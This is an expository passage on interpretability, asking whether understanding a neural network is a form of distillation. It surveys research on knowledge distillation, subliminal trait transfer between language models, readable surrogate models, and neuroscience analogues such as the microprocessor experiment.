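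The experiment is limited because it compares two ways of finding a network rather than two runs of one training recipe. The networks are also tiny, and the detailed comparisons cover only a skull, a butterfly and an apple. But it does show that a person can know a network's architecture and everything it outputs without knowing how it is organised inside. The addition networks are better evidence that similar recipes can lead to different methods, since transformers trained on the same sums didn't all use the same method.

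Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too. GPT-3, a model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three tries, but got the same sum wrong all three times when it was about chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it used different methods for the two versions, though six answers are weak evidence. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. It may have learned one general method or just more special cases, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

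### Does the difference inside matter?

One reply is that how a network draws a skull doesn't matter as long as the skull is right. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this by training networks further. Their simplest example is the function y = |x|, which turns −3 into 3 and leaves 3 as it is. They built some networks by hand so that a single weight k sets the slope on both sides of zero, giving y = k|x|. They trained others from scratch to produce the same outputs.

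They then trained both kinds further, using only positive values of x, first towards a slightly different slope and then back to the original. They repeated this many times and measured the error for negative values, which the networks hadn't seen since the start. A hand-built network can learn the new slope by changing k, so both sides change together. In the other networks, a change that corrects the positive side can make the negative side less accurate. The hand-built networks forgot much less, and so did the Picbreeder networks in a similar test with pictures. The advantage disappears if the new slope is too far from the old one, because training then breaks up the tidy structure too.

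Two networks may produce the same output for every input and still respond very differently to the same further training. Predicting how a network will change therefore requires knowing something about its internal structure.

There is also evidence that networks tend to turn out alike. Simon and colleagues review studies in which networks with different starting weights, widths or architectures developed similar activations, and larger and better-performing networks were more alike. In one study, image generators of different designs produced almost identical pictures from the same random noise. If this holds widely, an account of one network could apply to many others, and the skull example may be a poor guide to large models. But how similar two networks appear depends heavily on the measure, and researchers haven't agreed on one. A measure of overall similarity might also miss the kind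 of difference that Kumar and colleagues found.

Engineers can also influence what forms inside a network by changing how it is trained. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a network to draw a butterfly while a second network tried to compress and reconstruct its activations. The first network's error measure included the reconstruction error, which favoured regular activations. The butterfly looked nearly the same as one from ordinary training, but the neurons' pictures followed its symmetry much better. In a separate experiment with division modulo 97, a transformer trained this way generalised to new problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps, not counting the second network's training.

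The networks are small, and Sheppard and colleagues judged the butterfly's structure by eye. Still, the result gives people who understand training a way to make networks more orderly, even if they can't yet explain those networks. Lehman and Stanley tried a more direct way. They trained new networks to copy a tidy network's internal activations as well as its outputs, and the copies also forgot less.

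## Is understanding a network a form of distillation?

Lehman and Stanley made their tidy copies by training one network to imitate another. Engineers distil a large teacher network into a smaller student in the same way, because large networks are slow and expensive to run. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and its usual form.

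A person who learns to predict what a network will do also ends up with something much smaller that behaves like it. So perhaps she understands the network because she has distilled it into her head.

### Softened probabilities

An image classifier gives each label a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score for label i, and T is a number called the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the teacher sees a photograph of a husky and has only three labels to choose from:

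| Label | Teacher's score | Correct answer | Teacher at T = 1 | Teacher at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| husky | 9 | 100% | 95.2% | 70.5% |
| wolf | 6 | 0% | 4.7% | 25.9% |
| sandal | 0 | 0% | 0.01% | 3.5% |

From the correct label, the student learns only that the picture shows a husky. The teacher's probabilities also show that it looks far more like a wolf than a sandal. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities of the wrong labels are so small that they hardly affect training, but at 3 they are large enough to matter.

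During training, each step pushes the student's score for each label up or down in proportion to p − q, where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. Suppose the student, also at a temperature of 3, gives 60% to husky and 20% to each of the others. The teacher's probabilities push husky up by 0.105 and wolf up by 0.059, and push sandal down by 0.165. Training on the correct answer alone would push husky up by 0.4 and the other two down by 0.2 each, so this example would not teach the student that a husky looks more like a wolf than like a sandal.

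Engineers often combine both sources of information in one error measure:

L = α · H(correct answer, student at T = 1) + (1 − α) · T² · H(teacher at T, student at T)

H is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the target's. The gradients from the teacher's probabilities shrink as the temperature rises, and the factor T² compensates for this. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a small α, which makes the student learn mostly from the teacher. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

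"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tests distillation on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network with two layers of 1,200 neurons made 67 mistakes on the test images. A smaller network with two layers of 800 neurons made 146 mistakes after ordinary training, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities.

In another run, the student's training images included no 3s. The student still recognised most of the 3s in the test, and it got 98.6% of them right after a correction for its general tendency to score "3" too low. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits.

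### Three places to put what a network has learned

Hinton and colleagues note that people tend to equate a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how the knowledge could move to a network of a different shape. They prefer to think of it as the mapping from inputs to outputs. On this view, anything that reproduces the mapping has the knowledge, whatever it is made of.

*Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) uses the word "distillation" for any transfer of knowledge from a cumbersome model to a convenient one. This definition allows for several kinds of convenience. A phone needs a smaller network. An auditor needs a model she can read, such as a decision tree, an equation or a short program. A doctor who has to decide on the spot whether to trust a network's answer needs a model simple enough to keep in her head.

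The thesis is that understanding a network means having distilled it into one's own head. This explains why someone can have all the weights on a disk and understand nothing, since nothing has passed from the disk into her head. It also explains why memorising the network's past answers isn't enough, because a student network that had only memorised its training pictures would fail on new ones. The thesis allows for degrees of understanding, which we can measure by how often the person's predictions match the network's outputs.

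Like understanding, distillation can take a student beyond its examples. The student network that had never seen a 3 could recognise one, much as a person who understands a rule can apply it to a new case. Human memory can't hold millions of weights, so whatever a person who understands a network has in her head must be far shorter than the network itself. This connects the thesis to accounts that treat understanding as compression.

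If the thesis is right, it should matter how well distillation works, and what exactly it transfers.

### Students that don't match their teachers

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, separate two things that engineers often run together. Generalisation is how well the student does on new inputs. Fidelity is how closely it matches the teacher, and one way to measure it is

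agreement = inputs on which both choose the same label / all inputs

In an easy case, fidelity was very high. A small network trained on only 200 handwritten digits got about 85% of the test digits right. It was then distilled into a second network with the same architecture, using hundreds of thousands of images. The student chose the same label as the teacher, right or wrong, more than 99% of the time.

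Students copied their teachers much less closely on photographs. The teacher was a larger network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures with 100 labels. The student again had the same architecture as the teacher, so in principle it could have matched it perfectly, but the two agreed on less than 80% of new pictures. When the student had relatively few pictures to learn from, it was more accurate than its teacher, which would have been impossible if it had copied the teacher perfectly. When five networks together acted as the teacher, the best of many training methods reached 86% agreement.

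Even these figures overstate how much the student learned from its teacher. Two networks that are both usually right will often agree without either having copied the other. For example, a network that is right 95% of the time must agree at least 70% of the time with one that is right 75% of the time. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained more students on a different teacher and compared them with the original teacher. These students often matched it nearly as well as its own student did.

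A shortage of examples was not the main reason. The student often failed to match the teacher even on the pictures used for distillation, and training it for 5,000 passes instead of 300 raised agreement on those pictures only from 79% to 83%. To find out whether a perfect copy was within reach at all, Stanton and colleagues started the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones:

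θ(student) = λ · θ(teacher) + (1 − λ) · θ(random)

With λ at 0.25 or less, training produced a poor copy. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. So a good copy existed, but training could find it only by starting close to it.

Later work has found the same gap, but researchers disagree about how much it matters. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that students never match their teacher completely, but that those that match it more closely gain more when data are scarce. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation can improve language models' performance on reasoning tasks without making them reason much like their teachers, and that agreement with the teacher is only weakly related to performance.

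This is a problem for the thesis, because if students can improve without copying their teachers closely, a person who gets better at a task by studying a network may not have copied it closely either.

### Traits that nobody saw in the data

Distillation can also transfer more than anyone intended. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. Then they trained a second copy of the original model on only those numbers. When asked about its favourite animal, this student now tended to answer "owl".

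In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with other animals. Their teacher continued lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550", and they threw out every answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators, which left 10,000 examples. They then asked the student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each. In one condition, "wolf" appeared in 50.4% of the answers, up from 8.9% before training.

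How can numbers carry a fondness for wolves? Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked inside the models. They compared the teacher's activations with and without the instruction to love an animal, and took the average difference:

v(teacher) = average of [activations with the instruction − activations with a neutral one]

Adding this list of numbers, a steering vector, to the activations of a model without the instruction has much the same effect as the instruction. It shifts the model's choice of animal and slightly shifts which numbers the model generates. A student trained on those generated numbers develops a similar shift in its own activations, because the shift helps it predict them, and so it also acquires the preference for the animal.

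The interventions support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed the steering vector from the teacher while it was writing, almost none of the preference reached the student. When they undid the corresponding change in a trained student, more than half of its preference disappeared. The account also predicts which preferences will spread. They tested preferences for 16 animals, and students did not pick up the four whose vectors had no effect on a model's answers.

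Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. Their students, like Blank and colleagues', learned by LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a restricted correction to them. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standard opening instructions used during training. Students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of their answers with those instructions, but in only 12.9% without them.

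Blank and colleagues agree that, in language models, the preference passes on only with LoRA. But *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a similar effect in a simpler setting. A network learns to recognise digits and has extra "ghost" outputs that its training ignores. These outputs still change, because they depend on the same inner layers. A student that starts from the same initial weights then learns to match only the ghost outputs, and only on random noise. The student gets better at recognising digits, even though its training includes no digits or labels.

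The starting weights matter in both settings. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the student has to share the teacher's internal structure so that the same slight shift in the numbers corresponds to the same preference. Shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. Stanton and colleagues, by contrast, found that student and teacher did not agree more when they merely began training from the same weights. One likely reason is that the students in the animal experiments start much closer to the teacher, with exactly the same weights and only the instruction missing.

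A person reading the 10,000 lists would find no mention of owls or wolves, and she couldn't learn the teacher's preference from them as the student does, because her brain doesn't share the model's weights. The student has acquired the preference, but nothing in it amounts to knowledge of where the preference came from. Something similar can probably happen to people. A loan officer who works beside a biased network for a year might gradually start to turn down the same applicants without noticing. She would have acquired the network's bias without understanding the network any better.

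### Trees and equations

Engineers can also distil a network into something made to be read. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, did this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. At each fork of their tree, a filter with one weight per pixel gives the probability of going right:

p(right) = σ(β · (w · x + b))

Here x is the picture, w is the filter, b is a constant, β controls how decisive the choice is, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. After eight forks the picture reaches a leaf, which holds a fixed probability for each digit. The eight filters along the path explain the answer. One filter in a smaller tree detects the two strokes that would turn a 3 into an 8.

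The tree got at most 94.45% of the test images right when trained directly on the digits, and 96.76% when trained on a mixture of the correct answers and the network's probabilities. The network got 99.21% right. Of the 10,000 test images, the tree trained on the mixture got 324 wrong and the network got 79 wrong, so they must give different answers on at least 245.

The tree is also less readable than it sounds. A person can follow one path, but the whole tree has 255 forks with 784 pixel weights each, or about 200,000 numbers. Even where the tree and the network agree, they reach the answer differently. Frosst and Hinton say that the tree mimics what the network does but "works in a completely different way". This difference doesn't matter for their aim, which was to use the tree instead of the network.

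*Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) points out that if the teacher is too confident, its probabilities are almost the same as the correct labels, so distilling it into such a tree has little benefit.

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, stayed much closer to the network's own workings. They trained networks to predict how simulated particles accelerate. One part of each network takes a pair of particles and computes a "message", a list of up to 100 numbers. The network adds up all the messages to a particle, and another part turns the sum into an acceleration. The structure they gave the networks suits the problem because the forces on a body add up in the same way in Newton's physics.

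They then checked whether the messages were forces. For particles that attract each other with a force proportional to 1/r², in two dimensions, the true forces explained almost none of the variation in an ordinary network's messages (R² = 0.004). When training penalised large messages, so that most of the 100 numbers in each message shrank to nearly zero, the forces explained 99%. For electrically charged particles, though, R² was 0.004 even with the penalty, and only a network limited to two numbers per message did well (R² = 0.947).

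A search program then looked for a short formula that gave the same results as each part of the network, and recovered known laws of force. Working on one part at a time makes the search far easier. If there are a billion candidate formulas for each of two parts, trying every pair takes 10¹⁸ attempts, while searching for each formula separately takes two billion.

The same method produced a new formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter at one place from the masses of structures nearby. Cranmer and colleagues report that the formulas also did better than the networks on data unlike the training data. This is good for physicists, but it counts both for and against the thesis, since a formula that is right where the network is wrong isn't a faithful copy of the network. The researchers wanted to understand the particles, and after putting the formulas together they refit the constants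 to the data rather than to the network.

### When a readable copy is possible

Whether a network has a readable copy at all depends on what it has learned. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, gives the problem a precise form. Given a network f and a class of simpler models, such as small decision trees, one has to find a member g of that class for which

error(g) = P[ g(x) ≠ f(x) ]

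is small on inputs x of the kind the network will meet. What sets this apart from ordinary learning is that whoever does the distilling can look at the weights, and not only at the outputs.

Looking inside a network can make it much easier to distill. Suppose a trained network in effect computes a decision tree, in which one step might be "over 60 and a smoker". If the network represents each such step as a weighted sum of activations, Boix-Adserà's algorithm can find the whole tree. When the inputs are random strings of zeros and ones, the time this takes grows only moderately with the size of the tree. The best earlier method, which could use only the network's outputs, was slower on large trees. In tests, the algorithm also recovered decision trees from networks that had learned them.

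He proves as well that examples are rarely the bottleneck if a perfect copy exists. To get an error below ε with a chance of failure below δ, one needs a number of examples proportional to

log(1/δ) / ε

For 1% in both cases, the number of examples needed is about 460 times some constant, however large the network is. But the proof doesn't give a fast way to find the copy. If no perfect copy exists, finding the best imperfect one may take vastly more examples.

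These results support part of the thesis. They describe conditions under which a network that nobody can read can be converted, without loss, into a tree that a person could read. But the algorithm only extracts a tree that was already there. Boix-Adserà acknowledges that networks also learn functions that no small tree can represent, so we shouldn't expect an arbitrary network to have a simple copy.

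### What the grandmasters learned

The most direct attempt to teach people something a network has learned is a chess experiment by Schut, Tomašev, Been Kim and colleagues (2023), described in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They looked for concepts in AlphaZero that go beyond what chess players already know, and picked out positions that show each concept clearly. Four leading grandmasters studied such positions, and all four got better at solving them.

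*How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025) describes the general procedure in four stages. The researcher decides what the explanation has to achieve, finds where the network encodes a concept, checks that the concept affects what the network does, and translates it into a form people can use. The third stage matters most here because, without it, the researchers might have taught the grandmasters a pattern that is present in AlphaZero's activations but does not affect its choice of moves.

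Four players are too few to show how well the method would work for others, but the result does show that humans can learn some of what AlphaZero had learned.

This is distillation into a person's head, and it worked. But the grandmasters learned about chess, not about AlphaZero, much as a piano student can pick up her teacher's phrasing without learning anything about her teacher's brain.

The difference between understanding a network and understanding its subject is easy to miss with AlphaZero, because a strong move and the move AlphaZero would make are so often the same. The difference is clearer with the wolf classifier. When it mistakes a husky in the snow for a wolf, someone who wants to understand wolves should ignore it, but someone who wants to understand the classifier must be able to predict the mistake.

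### Must a stand-in be wrong?

Many explanations offered to the public are in effect distillations. A bank, for instance, may make decisions with a complicated network and explain them with a simpler model that gives nearly the same answers. Rudin (2018) objects to this practice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* and thinks it could do serious harm in criminal justice and healthcare. She argues that if the simple model always agreed with the network, the bank could use the simple model instead. If the bank keeps the network, the two must sometimes differ, and the explanation is wrong in those cases.

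Suppose a bank uses a simpler stand-in model to explain its network's loan decisions, and the two models agree on 950 of 1,000 applications. For the other 50, the stand-in gives reasons for the opposite of the bank's decision. A customer can't easily tell whether the reasons she gets are any better, because even when the stand-in matches the network's decision about her, it may reach that decision in a different way, as Frosst and Hinton's tree does.

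Rudin would rather people built readable models from the start. Under her proposal, as stated in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model is about as accurate. Frosst and Hinton's tree would meet her demand if it replaced the network, because the path through the tree is how the tree decides. But it misclassifies 245 more digits in every 10,000 than the network does.

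The philosopher Will Fleisher replied in 2022 that a stand-in can explain despite being false in places, just as idealised models such as the ideal gas law do. On his view, a simple model of the bank's network could show customers and regulators the main factors behind its decisions while leaving out many minor ones.

Fleisher is right that an explanation can be wrong in some cases and still be useful, and Rudin's argument doesn't show otherwise. But physicists know roughly when the attraction between molecules becomes important, for instance when the gas is dense and cold. To defend its stand-in by comparison with physics, a bank has to know which customers the stand-in fails for. It also has to have checked, by changing customers' details one at a time, that the factors the stand-in leaves out make little difference to the network's decision.

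The two also suit different people. A regulator who wants to know whether the network generally penalises people for their postcode can learn this from a stand-in that is right about 950 cases. A customer who wants to know why the bank turned her down needs an explanation of her own case. For her, a readable model that makes the decision itself is clearly better, if the bank can find one that is accurate enough.

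### What has to be added

There are now several kinds of counterexample to the thesis, and each suggests an extra condition. A student can match a network's outputs without sharing its mechanism, just as the clock and pizza networks both get every sum right by different methods. So what a person learns from a network has to be faithful to the steps the network takes.

A distilled network, or student, can be smaller than its teacher and no easier to understand. In Hinton and colleagues' experiment, the teacher had about 2.4 million weights and the student about 1.3 million, and nobody could read either network. So for distillation to count as understanding, the person trying to understand the network has to be able to read the result.

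The loan officer copies a network without knowing it, and the grandmasters learn chess from one. So to understand a network, a person must also think of what she has learned as being about the network, and be able to use it to answer new questions, such as what would happen if an engineer removed a layer or changed the training photographs. The students in Stanton's experiments only had to choose a label.

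A defender of the thesis could build these conditions into distillation, since a student need not be trained or tested on outputs alone. Lehman and Stanley's copies also had to match the activations, and Cranmer and colleagues fitted their formulas to the network's parts. The defender could also require the student to match the teacher after every intervention, which comes close to the definition of causal abstraction. A student that passed this test would have the teacher's mechanism as well as its behaviour.

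But if someone's account of a network is faithful, readable and useful for answering new questions about it, she understands the network, however she came by the account. Nanda and colleagues found the circles in their addition network by analysing its weights, without training anything to imitate it. A student who reads their paper and works through the examples can understand the network too. We can call both cases distillation in the broad sense, since something about a large network ends up in a small space. But in that sense, the thesis that understanding is distillation is hard to deny and explains little, because everything people know about large things has to fit in their heads.

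Distillation, in the narrow sense of learning to reproduce outputs, is neither necessary for understanding (as the addition network shows) nor sufficient for it (as the loan officer shows). It is better seen as one way to produce candidate descriptions. A distilled tree or equation may describe the network, but somebody has to test whether it does.

The research on distillation offers a test that the philosophers' accounts lack: Stanton and colleagues' comparison with a student of a different teacher. Suppose a radiologist studies a network's answers until she can predict 90% of them. To check whether she has learned about that network in particular, we can ask her to predict the answers of a second network that she has never studied. If she gets 89% right, she has mostly learned what tumours look like. If she gets only 70% right, she has learned something about the first network. The grandmasters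 could take the same test by predicting AlphaZero's moves in positions where an equally strong program plays a different move.

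## Do the same standards work for brains?

Neuroscientists have no established explanation of the brain to check their results against, so they can't easily tell whether their methods lead to understanding or only to results that look like it. Some researchers have therefore tried biologists' methods on machines that engineers already understand.

### A radio and a games console

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik noticed that the more people in his field found out about some things, the less they seemed to understand them. By 2002 there were over 23,000 publications on p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, but its purpose had only become more mysterious. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), Lazebnik imagines how biologists would try to repair an old transistor radio.

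Biologists would buy many working radios of the same kind, sort the hundred or so parts by shape and colour, and then remove them one at a time. Someone would find that the music depends on a wire connecting a long metal object to the rest of the radio, and they would name this object the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory would then show that some radios don't need it but do need an object made of graphite, the Really Important Component. An engineer would probably have recognised the two objects as aerials for different wavebands, but the biologists would argue about which one matters until someone found the switch that selects between them.

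The biologists would end up with a list of all the radio's parts and connections, and of what happens when each part is missing. They could use it to find and replace a burnt-out part. But they couldn't repair a radio that is out of tune, because the tuning doesn't show in how the parts look or how they are connected. An engineer could, and Lazebnik thinks this is because engineers have a better language. A circuit diagram gives each part's electrical values in a notation that all engineers read the same way, and they can spot familiar groups of parts in it, such as an amplifier.

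This is only a thought experiment, and the real radio stayed broken, partly because its circuit diagram was lost. An exact notation also isn't enough by itself, as the weights of trained networks show. The engineer can read the diagram because she knows what an amplifier is for, and because other engineers built the radio out of such units.

Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a real experiment of this kind in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They studied the processor of an early Atari games console, a chip with 3,510 transistors, or tiny electrical switches. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out its connections precisely enough for a simulated copy to run the original games. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the copy started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then analysed the recordings as if they came from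 a brain.

Neuroscientists often learn what a brain area does by studying animals or patients in whom it is damaged. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of about as many others made no difference. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. Each of those 186 does some simple job, such as helping to add two numbers, that only one game needed during start-up. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from the same results that some transistors are specialized for Donkey Kong.

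Other methods also produced results that looked meaningful:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | Physically, there is only one type |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong link for a few transistors | The examples examined have no direct role in setting the brightness |
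| Averaging the activity in each area of the chip | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one area's past activity helps to predict another's | In Pitfall, no influence of the accumulator (which holds results) on the registers (which hold other numbers) | The accumulator does affect the registers |
| Summarising all the activity in six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

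Jonas and Kording could judge these results because they knew what a correct answer looks like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result, over and over. If the instruction is to add two numbers, it goes to a unit that contains adders. The simplest adder takes two digits a and b, each 0 or 1, and produces

sum digit = 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1, otherwise 0

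carry digit = 1 if both are 1, otherwise 0

so 1 + 1 gives 10, which is 2 in binary notation. Adders consist of logic gates, and logic gates consist of transistors. Many students of computer science learn this account, which says at each level what the parts do and how they produce the level above. None of the methods came close to it.

### Is a processor a fair test?

One objection is that a processor is a poor model of a brain. A small team designed the chip over a few years, whereas brains evolved. A typical neuron has thousands of inputs, but a transistor has three terminals. Brains can often cope with losing a few cells, and neighbouring areas may take over from a damaged one.

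Jonas and Kording accept these differences but point out that many of them should make the chip easier to understand. The chip has one type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It isn't noisy, and researchers can record or change any part of it. Jonas and Kording therefore see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

This reply is strong but not conclusive, because a method can suit one system and not another. A processor uses the same adder for everything, so looking for the transistors that belong to one game makes little sense. Some nervous systems, however, do have cells with narrow functions. Jonas and Kording mention that damaging a single neuron in a fly or a worm can markedly change the animal's behaviour. They also admit that they would have learned more from damaging transistors if they could have made the chip repeat one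 operation instead of starting up a whole game.

The experiment does show that these methods can give tidy, brain-like results without leading anyone to the right explanation. A fairer test might be a trained network whose mechanism researchers have already worked out, such as the one that adds numbers on circles. It learned what it does, as brains do, and its neurons have many inputs.

### How much fits in the genome

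Lillicrap and Kording argue that if people understand the recipe for training an artificial network much better than they understand the trained network, the same is probably true of brains. They conclude that neuroscientists should study how brains develop and learn.

The argument relies on a limit to what an animal can inherit. Human DNA has about three billion letters, and because there are four possible letters, each takes two bits:

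3 billion letters × 2 bits = 6 billion bits

This is the most the genome can hold, and much of the genome is repetitive or doesn't code for proteins. Only about 20,000 genes code for proteins, and most of those have nothing specifically to do with the brain. An adult brain has around 100 trillion connections. At just one bit each, they would take 10¹⁴ bits, more than 16,000 times the genome's limit. So the genome can't list the connections one by one and can only specify general rules, such as which types of cell connect to which, and how connections change with experience.

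This limit does not apply to what a person learns. Lillicrap and Kording hope that what is inherited can be described more briefly, and they suggest how each branch of neuroscience could focus on it. Researchers who map the wiring of brains could look for recurring patterns that are probably inherited, instead of recording exactly which cell connects to which. Those who switch cells on and off could target the signals that drive learning. Those who find that neurons respond to some feature could ask what goal, structure and learning rule would have produced that response.

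The genome can hold at most six billion bits, which is 750 megabytes, or about 375,000 pages of text, while a training recipe takes a few pages. The rules for building a brain may be far shorter than this limit, but the limit doesn't show that they are. We also don't know that people learn more than they could inherit. Lillicrap and Kording say that people may know megabytes about each of the 30,000 or so kinds of object they recognise. At one megabyte each, the total would be 40 times what the genome can hold. But they are certain only that people know more than a few bytes about each kind, and at ten bytes each the total would be 300 kilobytes, a tiny fraction of what the genome can hold.

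Knowing the recipe for a brain would also leave much unexplained, as it does for artificial networks. A neurologist whose patient can no longer recognise faces needs to know what the damaged area did, and she may not be able to work that out from the rules by which it developed.

### Why a brain is not like a gas

Many neuroscientists hope for a description somewhere between single cells and behaviour that is short enough to communicate and still accurate. They often point to physics. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and nobody could list their positions and speeds. Yet physicists can predict a great deal from a few quantities, using the ideal gas law:

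pressure × volume = number of molecules × k × temperature

where k is a constant. If someone heats a sealed bottle from 300 to 330 kelvin, the pressure rises by a tenth, whatever the individual molecules are doing.

Lillicrap and Kording think the comparison with gases is misleading. Swapping two gas molecules makes no difference, and a molecule soon retains no trace of its earlier position. But each neuron may be unique, and its connections may reflect events from early in the animal's life. Averages work for gases because the details don't matter, whereas some of the details in a brain are what the animal has learned.

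Lillicrap and Kording do accept short models for some simpler tasks. When you turn your head, a reflex moves your eyes the other way so that what you see stays still. To a good approximation,

speed of the eyes = −g × speed of the head

where g is close to 1. If the head turns right at 30 degrees a second, the eyes turn left at about 30 degrees a second. No one needs to know a person's memories to predict this. The comparison with a gas may therefore work for some parts of the brain and fail for others, and researchers have to find out which.

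Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, replies more generally that Lillicrap and Kording give too much weight to what people find easy to understand today. She uses de Regt's distinction between understanding a theory and understanding a phenomenon, and says that they are concerned with the first, while science mainly aims at the second. A theory that one generation finds unintelligible may become intelligible as people develop better concepts and tools. She also quotes a comparison between a fixed preference for simple theories and a broken thermometer that always reads zero. Someone with that preference would choose a simple theory even if the true explanation were complicated.

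Thompson is right that today's limits may not last, but some will, since nobody will ever hold 100 trillion connections in mind at once. Lillicrap and Kording allow that brains could be easier to understand than artificial networks, for example if they consist of fairly separate modules, if their parts behave almost linearly, or if they are very noisy. Noise would help because neurons can't depend on tiny differences in imprecise signals, so an explanation can leave those differences out.

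### Does an image classifier explain vision?

The most successful models of one part of the brain are trained networks. The ventral visual stream is a series of brain areas that people and monkeys use to recognise objects. Researchers show the same photographs to a monkey and to a network that was trained to label photographs. They then look for a weighted sum of the network's activations that predicts how strongly a neuron in the monkey fires:

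predicted response = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here the a's are activations in one layer, and the researchers choose the w's and b to fit the recordings. They then test the formula on photographs they didn't use for fitting. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues report in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that these models can predict responses to new pictures much better than traditional models can. Critics reply that neuroscientists have just replaced one black box with another.

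Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that some of these networks are explanatory. In their view, explaining a system means describing its parts, what they do, how they are organised, and how this produces the system's behaviour. Philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan proposed in 2011 that the parts of an explanatory model must correspond to parts of the real mechanism. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) explains that Cao and Yamins relax this requirement to allow for abstraction, so the model's internal structure needn't be identical to the brain's. For example, a layer of the network might correspond to a whole brain area even if its individual artificial neurons don't all have counterparts there.

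The second part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021) says that we find a system intelligible when we understand how its behaviour depends on the factors that cause it. For a brain, these factors include what evolution selected for and how the animal developed. One could then partly explain why a brain area responds to certain shapes by showing that networks trained to recognise objects come to respond to them too, even if nobody can interpret their weights. Lillicrap and Kording recommend a similar approach.

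Two findings make it harder to accept these networks as they stand. People mostly recognise objects by shape, but many image classifiers rely more on texture, so a network can predict neural activity well and still recognise objects differently from people. The match between network layers and brain areas is also doubtful. In a 2022 study, Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love replaced a network's own activations with brain activity. Even activity from early visual areas led to the right labels only when it was fed into a later layer. If each layer did the job of one brain area, activity from early areas should have worked in early layers.

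Colaço and colleagues think the question of whether such networks explain vision is too vague, and that researchers should say which feature of the network explains which feature of vision. The order of the layers may help explain the order in which the brain processes a picture, even if the network learned in a completely different way from a monkey. If the layers don't match brain areas, that is evidence against the claim that they do, but not against the weaker claim that the brain also works in stages.

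### Does better prediction cost understanding?

Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks that neuroscientists give up understanding to get these accurate predictions. Her main example in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (2018) is the motor cortex, a brain area that helps control movement. Engineers record its neurons so that a paralysed person can move a cursor or a robotic arm by intending to.

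Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues introduced a simple way of reading these signals in 1986. They assumed that each neuron has a preferred direction. It fires most when the arm is about to move that way and least when the arm is about to move the opposite way:

firing rate = baseline + k · cos(angle between the movement and the preferred direction)

Adding up one arrow per neuron gives the intended movement. Each arrow points in the neuron's preferred direction if the neuron fires above baseline and in the opposite direction if it fires below, and its length is the difference between the firing rate and baseline. Suppose there are four neurons, which prefer right, left, up and down, and k is 1. Someone intends to move in a direction 30° above right. The "right" neuron fires 0.87 above its baseline and the "left" neuron 0.87 below, which gives arrows to the right with a total length of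 1.73. The "up" and "down" neurons together give 1.0 upwards. The sum points 30° above right, which matches the intended direction.

Neuroscientists now think both assumptions behind this method are false, because many neurons don't follow the cosine rule and the preferred directions aren't evenly spread. Still, people used the method for nearly three decades. When a person uses it to control a cursor they can see, the brain makes up for some of the method's errors. Later methods predict movements better, and the most accurate ones include recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in at the next moment. Nobody can look at such a network and see how a change in one neuron's firing would affect the arm.

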